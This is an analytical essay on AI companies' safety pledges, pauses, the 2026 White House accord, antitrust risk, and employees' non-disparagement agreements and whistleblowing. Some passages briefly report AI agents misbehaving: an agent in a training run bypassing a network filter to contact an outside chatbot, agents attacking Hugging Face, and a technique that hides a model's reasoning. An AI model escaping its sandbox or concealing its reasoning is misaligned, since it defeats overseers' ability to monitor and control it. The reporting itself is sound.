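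The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic will never slow down without a rule. But it was short, covered only part of the company's training, and came after a public embarrassment, when even an opportunistic company might have stopped. The old pledge was meant for a harder case, in which a model has become dangerous, nothing has yet gone wrong, and stopping would let a rival take the lead. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so, and a partial pause of several weeks probably falls short of that.

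Anthropic may soon face a harder case. Under the July version, a model counts as highly capable if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In November, METR tentatively estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, which resembles the second test. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed this threshold, it will have to decide whether it is clearly ahead of its rivals, which determines whether it has promised to wait.

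## Writing pledges that competitors can keep

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because it expected to be the only company keeping it. Other developers feel the same pressure. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A company that wants to hold back can still word its pledge so that rivals have a reason to follow, or at least no new reason to race.

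### Three forms of pledge

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to hold back a risky model until it has better safeguards or race ahead. Their payoffs match Ann's and Ben's. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. These payoffs cover everything the companies care about, including the chance of a disaster.

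Alder could pledge *unconditionally* to hold back. Birch would then get 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so the pledge would not stop Birch from racing. Alder could instead make a *conditional* pledge to hold back as long as Birch does and to race if Birch races. If each company immediately sees what the other is doing, the payoffs are as follows, with Alder's first.

| | Birch races | Birch pledges unconditionally | Birch pledges conditionally |
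|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder races** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alder pledges unconditionally** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Alder pledges conditionally** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

When both pledge conditionally, a company that raced instead would get 1 rather than 3, so mutual restraint is stable. Alder also loses nothing by pledging if Birch races anyway, because Alder gets 1 either way. But if both are already racing, neither gains by pledging alone, so the race may continue.

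The payoffs change if a company can race in secret for a while. Suppose Alder takes a quarter of the race to discover that Birch has broken its pledge. Birch then gets 5 for a quarter of the time and 1 for the rest, an average of 2, while Alder averages 0.75.

| | Birch keeps its pledge | Birch races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder keeps its pledge** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **Alder races in secret** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

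This is an assurance game, so each company's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. Alder should keep its pledge only if it is at least 20 percent confident that Birch will. In general, if cheating stays hidden for a share *d* of the race, Alder needs a confidence of at least *d*/(2 − 3*d*).

| Share of the race before cheating comes to light | Confidence Alder needs in Birch |
|---|---|
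| 10 percent | 6 percent |
| 25 percent | 20 percent |
| 40 percent | 50 percent |
| 45 percent | 69 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent |

Beyond one half, Alder does better by cheating even if it is certain that Birch will comply. Doubt also grows with the number of rivals. If Alder has five rivals, each 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is only 59 percent.

The third form is a *joint* pledge with verification, in which the companies agree on terms and let outsiders check compliance. Suppose that without inspectors, cheating would stay hidden for 60 percent of the race. Cheating would then yield 3.4, and conditional pledges would fail. If inspectors cut the hidden period to 10 percent of the race and cost each company 0.3, holding back yields 2.7 and cheating at most 1.4. Verification is therefore worth paying for here, but the companies first have to agree on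 terms, which can take a long time and may be illegal.

A pledge's default also matters when nobody knows what rivals are doing. A pledge that holds unless a rival turns out to be careless still binds the company in that case, but one that holds only once every rival turns out to be careful does not. Anthropic moved from the first kind toward the second in February 2026.

### The record from 2018 to 2025

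In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments at the White House. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described these as non-binding and limited to models more capable than any then available. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on what their models could do. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for judging whether the companies kept them.

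In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well without describing how, but a rival deciding whether to match them would have had no better evidence than these disclosures.

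At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes a British minister's statement that they had also committed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. About ten of them published by the deadline, the next summit in Paris in February 2025. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among those that did not, and xAI published only a draft. xAI promised a final version within three months and took about six. The deadline let everyone see who was late. No one could check the promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models in the same way, because each company set its own thresholds.

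In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 it dissolved the team responsible, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for far less than that. The pledge gave an amount but no yearly schedule, so for nearly four years OpenAI could have answered any complaint by saying it would provide the computing power later.

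In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a pledge would remove the incentive to race at the decisive stage, when concern for reputation restrains companies least. But OpenAI did not say who would estimate the chance or decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive to decide that its rival is not.

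OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a more carefully drafted escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. A release is a good trigger because everyone can see it, whereas not everyone can see whether a rival is "on track" to pass a threshold, the trigger in Anthropic's old policy. The clause's weaknesses are that OpenAI makes all these judgments itself and did not promise to restore its requirements if the rival improved. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could permanently lower safeguards across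 the industry.

### Amodei's pacing proposals

On September 12, 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
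2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, which it could take whatever its rivals did. The second step is a joint pledge, which he thought evaluators would make verifiable. He also said some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

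Rivals replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reported that Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. None of these replies committed a company to slow down if the others did, so each company's incentive to race was largely unchanged.

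On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over the work of improving itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

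Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that extreme capabilities are six model generations away, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. That is a fair complaint about safety, but one should expect a company to choose a shorter period for itself (14 days) than for everybody (60 days or more). The short period can still be useful if it shows that evaluators can check such a rule, which rivals would want to know before accepting a longer one.

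### The antitrust suit

Six days after the September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow development when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or to each company slowing down on its own.

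The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including many agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this creates a problem for anyone drafting an agreement to pause. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. But the more precisely rivals settle these points together, the more their document resembles a cartel's agreement about when to bring products to market.

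The suit's factual claim looks weak if it rests mainly on a day of public posts, since the replies contained no terms. But companies may fear a lawsuit even if they expect to win. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that Amodei had asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Without one, a company's safer course is probably to set its own terms and publish them. Even that carries some risk if a court treats an offer to slow down and a matching reply as an agreement.

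### OpenAI's pauses and its framework

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Under the Preparedness Framework, it must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking ability. On August 18 it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework required a halt only if OpenAI itself judged that it lacked the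 necessary safeguards.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and none clearly required a pause after an escape like this.

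So OpenAI held back at some disadvantage to itself, and apparently did more than its written policy required. This counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. But a rival could not have predicted either pause from the framework or known when it would end, so it had little basis for promising to pause alongside OpenAI.

### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four points. Each company is to:

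1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

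The accord is voluntary and created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the accord lacked the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports found in the 2023 commitments (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*).

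Companies can keep these promises whatever their rivals do, because audits and committees are a small burden compared with falling behind. The drawback is that no company promised to slow down or to withhold a model that failed an audit.

The companies set some deadlines at a meeting on December 3, CNA (2026) reported. They agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls into effect. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. By the same day they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the deadlines don't help them judge how good the auditor is.

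### Anthropic's draft bill

A law can bind every American developer at once and remove the antitrust problem. In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, and the company confirmed it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The disaster would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a risk. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could halt a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident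 reports.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, objected that the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that each order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. He doubted that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. The draft is detailed, with a numerical trigger, a judge, an expiry date and a reporting deadline, but he thought the trigger was so hard to meet that the other provisions may never be used.

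Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, particularly on emergency shutdowns. He acknowledged that people who don't trust the executive branch to use its powers fairly might want those powers to be weaker (his comments are quoted in Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had particular reason for such distrust. The Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

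Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the text translated proposals it had already published and did not include everything it wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this did not fix the central problem with the bill or with circulating it. Amodei wrote in his November essay that any federal bill should primarily be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, which is closer to the critics' position than the October draft was.

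### A drafting list

Suppose Alder decides to publish its own conditional pledge to hold back any model that passes a stated test of hacking ability until Alder has certain safeguards. The pledge needs to include five things.

1. *A named trigger.* Alder should name the event that frees it, such as Birch releasing a model that passes the same test without those safeguards. It should list the rivals that count, so that a careless newcomer with a weak model doesn't end the arrangement. It should also state that the pledge holds while the facts are unclear.

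2. *A named judge.* If Alder and Birch each have a 5 percent chance every quarter of wrongly concluding that the other is racing, the chance of getting through two years without a false alarm is 44 percent. With one outside judge who is equally fallible, it is 66 percent. Alder should name an evaluator that Birch would also trust, and set a deadline for the decision.

3. *A stated exit.* "When we are confident" is not an exit that anyone else can check. Alder could promise to resume its restraint if Birch adds the missing safeguards, and give the whole pledge an expiry date, after which it must renew the pledge or explain publicly why it won't.

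4. *A notice period.* If Birch needs four weeks to restart a paused project, Alder should give at least four weeks' notice before abandoning its pledge. Alder then gains no head start by leaving openly, and Birch has less reason to leave first out of fear.

5. *A consequence.* Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, says that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools, such as a duty to fix what they find. Alder could put money in the hands of a trustee, who would give it away if the judge found a breach. In the example where secret racing brings 3.4 and restraint brings 3, the deposit has to be worth more than 0.4 to Alder, and considerably more if a breach might never come to light.

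## Signing, keeping and refusing employee agreements

Outsiders often depend on a developer's employees to learn whether it keeps its pledges, but those employees have usually promised in writing to keep quiet about some things. A *confidentiality agreement* forbids them to reveal particular information, such as the design of an unreleased model. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids them to criticize the company, even if they use only public facts.

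Suppose a developer offers Eva, a safety researcher, a job worth 50 points more to her than her next best offer, but the contract forbids her to criticize the company for life. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will learn of a danger, in which case being free to talk about it would be worth 2,000 points to her. If she keeps her promises, the clause lowers the job's value to her by 100 points on average, so she should turn the job down as it stands. If she plans to wait and decide then whether to keep this promise, the clause doesn't seem to lower the job's value at all, and she will sign.

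A policy of keeping her word therefore moves the hard decision to the day she signs, when she can still bargain but knows least. If she had put the chance at 2 percent, the clause would have taken 40 points off the job's value and she would have accepted the job. Since she can't estimate the chance well, she does better to ask for an exception covering warnings about serious danger. If the company agrees, the rest of the clause may do her very little harm.

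### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes, that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. A follow-up in Vox, which North County Cruisers reposted, described exit papers that expired after seven days.

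Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He risked equity worth nearly $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. *OpenAI Exodus* quotes his estimate that this was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he kept the right to criticize OpenAI.

OpenAI's demand was closer to a threat than to an offer, since employees who signed got only what they thought they already owned. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* argued that the agreement was unenforceable, because contract law generally doesn't allow one side to add new terms without giving something in return, and the employment contract had warned staff only that they would have to sign a "general release" on leaving. The commenter had not seen the contracts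 or researched California law. If the argument is right, those who signed also have a moral excuse for breaking their promises, because the company did wrong in obtaining them.

A threat like this works only while people give in to it quietly, and the ban on mentioning the agreement kept colleagues from learning that they would face the same threat. OpenAI dropped the threat within days of Kokotajlo and Vox making it public. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it (Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post). Leaked documents then cast doubt on his last claim. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms.

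OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and emailed former staff to release them from non-disparagement agreements that bound only the employee. *OpenAI Fallout* points out that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the email, and that those who were still bound could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposes a remedy based on companies that post a notice saying they have never received a secret demand for client data, and take it down if they receive one. If former employees who are free to speak say so publicly, the silence of the others becomes evidence that they are still bound.

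### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter Right to Warn. They asked developers to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, set up an anonymous way to report them, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

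The last request was the most demanding. A company that grants it has agreed in advance to a stated exception, so an employee who uses it does not break her word. But someone has to decide whether the other processes have failed, and an alarmed employee may conclude too soon that they have. A contract could fix this with a deadline, for example by letting Eva go further if the board has not answered a written warning within 30 days.

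Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accusations accompanying the letter were thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. The signatories may have said little because their agreements forbade saying more. Readers could not tell whether the signatories had little to reveal or were keeping their promises, which is a drawback of honoring such agreements.

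### Promises the law will not enforce

A similar clause caused a dispute in Britain in 2026. On October 21 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other staff then found the same clause in their contracts. Dozens of them discussed it on an internal platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji.

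Part of that clause probably never had any legal force. Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of an agreement between worker and employer insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. Kirsch complained that the clause mentioned no exemption for such disclosures. A disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety, or another listed failure. If Liguori merely thinks the military contracts are wrong, her criticism may not reveal any of these failures, and the section would then not protect it.

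A void clause can still keep people quiet. One DeepMind employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban and concluded that it was meant to intimidate. People who take their promises seriously are especially easy to silence with such clauses, so Eva needs to know which of her terms are void. She wrongs nobody by ignoring those, because her employer could not reasonably have counted on them.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On November 3 a spokesperson said Google had removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. Existing contracts did not change, and current staff told The Washington Post that theirs should be changed too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. They had good reason to insist, because someone deciding whether to speak in ten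 years can rely much more safely on an amended contract than on an executive's message, which a successor may not feel bound by.

Legal protection for American whistleblowers depends heavily on whom they tell. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that California law generally protects whistleblowers from dismissal only if they report internally or go to the government or law enforcement, and does not protect them if they go to the press or a private organization. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, also has whistleblower provisions, and Eva should ask a lawyer whether they cover her job and the danger she has in mind. The *Right to Warn* signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

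### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Balesni had been promoting the proposal that developers avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, only after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it and he removed company secrets. Korbak was working with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

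On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made the model's thinking harder to see. OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats on Signal, a messaging app. Hindustan Times reports that Greenblatt denies being the source and that the three researchers deny ever giving confidential information to outsiders. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* collects the reasons each researcher says OpenAI gave.

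| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, which implied that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

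On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

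OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that it agreed about monitoring. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

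Outsiders cannot tell from any of this who is right, because a company that had punished dissent would deny it, as would an employee who had leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, though he grants that a company with good reasons might be unable to share them. But OpenAI could have given each researcher a specific reason in writing, which Korbak says he never got. Without such reasons, the researchers' colleagues cannot tell which conduct to avoid, and the cautious ones will avoid outside safety groups altogether.

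Employees can reduce this danger. If Eva's work involves talking to outsiders, she should get written permission that names the people and the subjects, and use channels her employer has approved. Some of the researchers' Signal messages were set to disappear. Korbak calls this a basic security practice, but he and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited it against them. Employees also cannot use deleted messages to defend themselves.

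### Who bears the loss

Arguments for keeping promises usually consider the person who receives the promise, but secrecy can also harm people who took no part in the agreement. Suppose a mill owner pays a hired hand to say nothing about the mill's machinery, and the hand then discovers a crack in the dam. The owner can release the hand from his promise, but the families downstream never agreed to it. Although the promise still covers the machinery, the owner had no right to buy the hand's silence about the families' safety. He also cannot complain that he relied on that silence without admitting that he wanted to be able to hide a danger.

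Routine leaking also harms other people, including safety researchers. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year by letting its ten safety researchers see its most sensitive work, and would lose 100 points from a serious leak. If each researcher has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent and the expected loss is about 5 points, so the company lets them in. If each has a 2 percent chance, the expected loss rises to about 18 points, and the company does better to shut out all ten, including those who would never leak. Each leak for a good cause also gives executives an argument for narrowing what outside evaluators may see.

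Eva can respect both considerations with a policy she would be willing to announce when hired. She will keep ordinary secrets even when she thinks publishing one would do some good, but she won't conceal a grave danger from people who could prevent it. A company that intends to deal with dangers properly loses little by employing someone with this policy. Bullock takes a similar view of ordinary secrets, since he thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

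### What to try first

The easiest time to deal with an agreement is before signing it. Eva should ask for every document she will have to sign, including any she will get when she leaves, because OpenAI's staff learned too late what a "general release" might contain. She should also look for terms that make it hard to resign, such as non-compete clauses, which keep people who leave from joining a rival for a time. California does not enforce these clauses. Google DeepMind has used them, and a former employee urged staff not to sign them. Google called its contracts standard and said it used such clauses selectively (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*).

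Next she should negotiate. She can offer to protect technical secrets indefinitely if the company drops the non-disparagement clause, or limits it to her time there, and if the contract states that she may take safety concerns to the board, regulators and named evaluators. If the company refuses even the exception for regulators, she learns something about the company while she can still go elsewhere.

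If something worries Eva after she has signed, she should use the channels that the law or the contract protects. These are not always safe or effective. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board, though Mowshowitz cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only his side of the story. Kirsch raised the non-disparagement clause in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and says nothing changed. But a dated report creates a record and gives the company a chance to fix the problem or explain why Eva is mistaken.

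If the channels fail, she can ask for release. OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2026 both at least partly gave way after public pressure, so an employee can reasonably ask together with colleagues. She should request permission to make a specific statement to a specific audience, since that is easier to grant than freedom to say anything, and get the answer in writing.

The employee's next option is to resign. This ends her part in work she objects to, but she still has a duty of confidentiality and loses her access and influence inside the company. However, resigning can add weight to what she is free to say. William Saunders resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about highly capable AI on its own. He told a Senate committee this in September 2024 and asked for independent oversight and mandatory transparency (Saunders 2024).

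She should consider breaking her word only after all this, and only over a danger serious enough that a reasonable employer would have accepted the exception in advance. If people may die within days, she can skip the slower steps. She should reveal only what others need to know to act, and tell those who can act before she tells the public. She should speak under her own name and accept the consequences, including returning any money the company paid for her silence. Liguori spoke to the BBC under her own name and said that her contract forbade it. That exposed her to a lawsuit, but it also let the public judge her reasons and led her former colleagues to read their own contracts.

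## Keeping agreements among safety organizations

Many of the outsiders Eva might want to talk to work for nonprofits that study or campaign about the risks of AI. These groups also make agreements with one another, most of them informal. They need promises even though they all want AI to turn out well, because people who share a broad aim can disagree about what serves it, as Ann does with her hospital and Ben with his school. Some groups want to work inside the AI companies, and others want to stop those companies. The groups also apply to the same funders, recruit the same researchers and show each other unpublished work.

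80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that someone who takes a job another member of the community would have taken frees that person for other work. This makes competition for staff less harmful, but it does little to help a group that loses its only engineer a month before a deadline.

Suppose Cedar, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows a draft finding to Dogwood, which campaigns for stricter laws. Dogwood promises not to use the finding until Cedar publishes it. Then a bill comes to a vote sooner than expected, and Dogwood's staff believe the finding would sway the vote. They want nothing for themselves, and they think Cedar would be glad if the bill passed. If Cedar can foresee that Dogwood would break its promise for these reasons, it will not show Dogwood its drafts.

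### Why a community may need higher standards

In 2017 the research team of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can, argued that such people should be unusually considerate. For Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Considering Considerateness*, this includes being honest and reliable. They think the direct benefits are usually small, but that there are four indirect effects, which can be large:

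- on one's own reputation;
- on trust and cooperation within the community;
- on the community's reputation with outsiders;
- on trust in society at large.

Ordinary concern for reputation covers only the loss of trust in the group that breaks its promise. Suppose that using the draft early would do 3 points of good, but Dogwood would lose 2 points because Cedar would stop sharing its work. If Dogwood considers only its own reputation, it should break its promise. But suppose twenty other groups hear of the breach, and each does 0.2 points of harm by becoming a little more guarded with everyone. Those 4 points of added harm outweigh the 3 points of good, even if Dogwood is about to close and has no reputation to protect. Repeated dealings gave Ann no such reason to help Ben in her last week, but the argument from wider harm works only for people who care what happens to the other groups.

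The argument also depends on the breach being discovered. If Dogwood is closing and the chance of discovery is below 75 percent, the expected harm falls below 3 points and the argument favors breaking the promise. Schubert and colleagues compare considerateness to an investment, so the argument is also weaker for someone who thinks most of the good must be done in the next few years, as some people who work on AI safety do.

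They add that a broken promise may discredit people known for judging acts by their results more than it would others, because outsiders already suspect them of thinking that the end justifies the means. All this is plausible, but they offer no measurements and call their own analysis "quite cursory".

### Cooperating with groups one thinks harmful

Dogwood may not value the other groups' work. If it thought most of them made matters worse, it would hardly mind their losses. Brian Tomasik, a writer concerned with reducing suffering, considered this harder case in *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk.

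In his example, two clubs promote rival text editors at the same fair. Each thinks the other does harm and counts each signup for the other as losing half a signup of its own. An hour spent publicizing the fair brings each club 10 signups, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings that club 15 and its rival none. An hour of publicity is worth 5 to the club that does it (10 minus half of 10) and an hour on the booth is worth 15, so each works on its booth. They end with 15 signups each, worth 7.5. If both had publicized the fair, they would have had 20 each, worth 10. The clubs face a prisoner's dilemma even though each would like the other to fail.

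Repeated dealings can solve this problem, as they can for the farmers, but the clubs must care more about the future than the farmers do. If each club counts a signup for the other side as a loss of *h*, then by the earlier formula each must give the next round a weight of at least (1 + 2*h*)/(2 + *h*).

| Value to a club of one signup for its rival | Weight needed on the next round |
|---|---|
| Half a gain | 0 |
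| Nothing | 0.50 |
| A quarter of a loss | 0.67 |
| Half a loss (Tomasik's case) | 0.80 |
| Three quarters of a loss | 0.91 |

Groups that partly share an aim may therefore need no enforcement, while groups that think each other harmful can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Tomasik recommends helping groups with other values when this requires little sacrifice and benefits them a lot, unless those groups are defecting against you.

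Tomasik admits that his stronger reasons, such as reputation and gratitude, apply only when others can see what you do. Other reasons apply even in secret. One is that you may be wrong about values, so other people's beliefs are some evidence of what you would believe on reflection. Another, contributed by Caspar Oesterheld, is that people who reason alike will tend to choose alike, though Tomasik doubts that most humans are similar enough for this to matter much. Against secret cheating, he relies mainly on the risk of exposure, and he thinks it best to actually be someone who wants to help. He concedes that this may involve "a little bit of faith". His position resembles Gauthier's move from acts to dispositions, but he doesn't give Gauthier's argument for that move.

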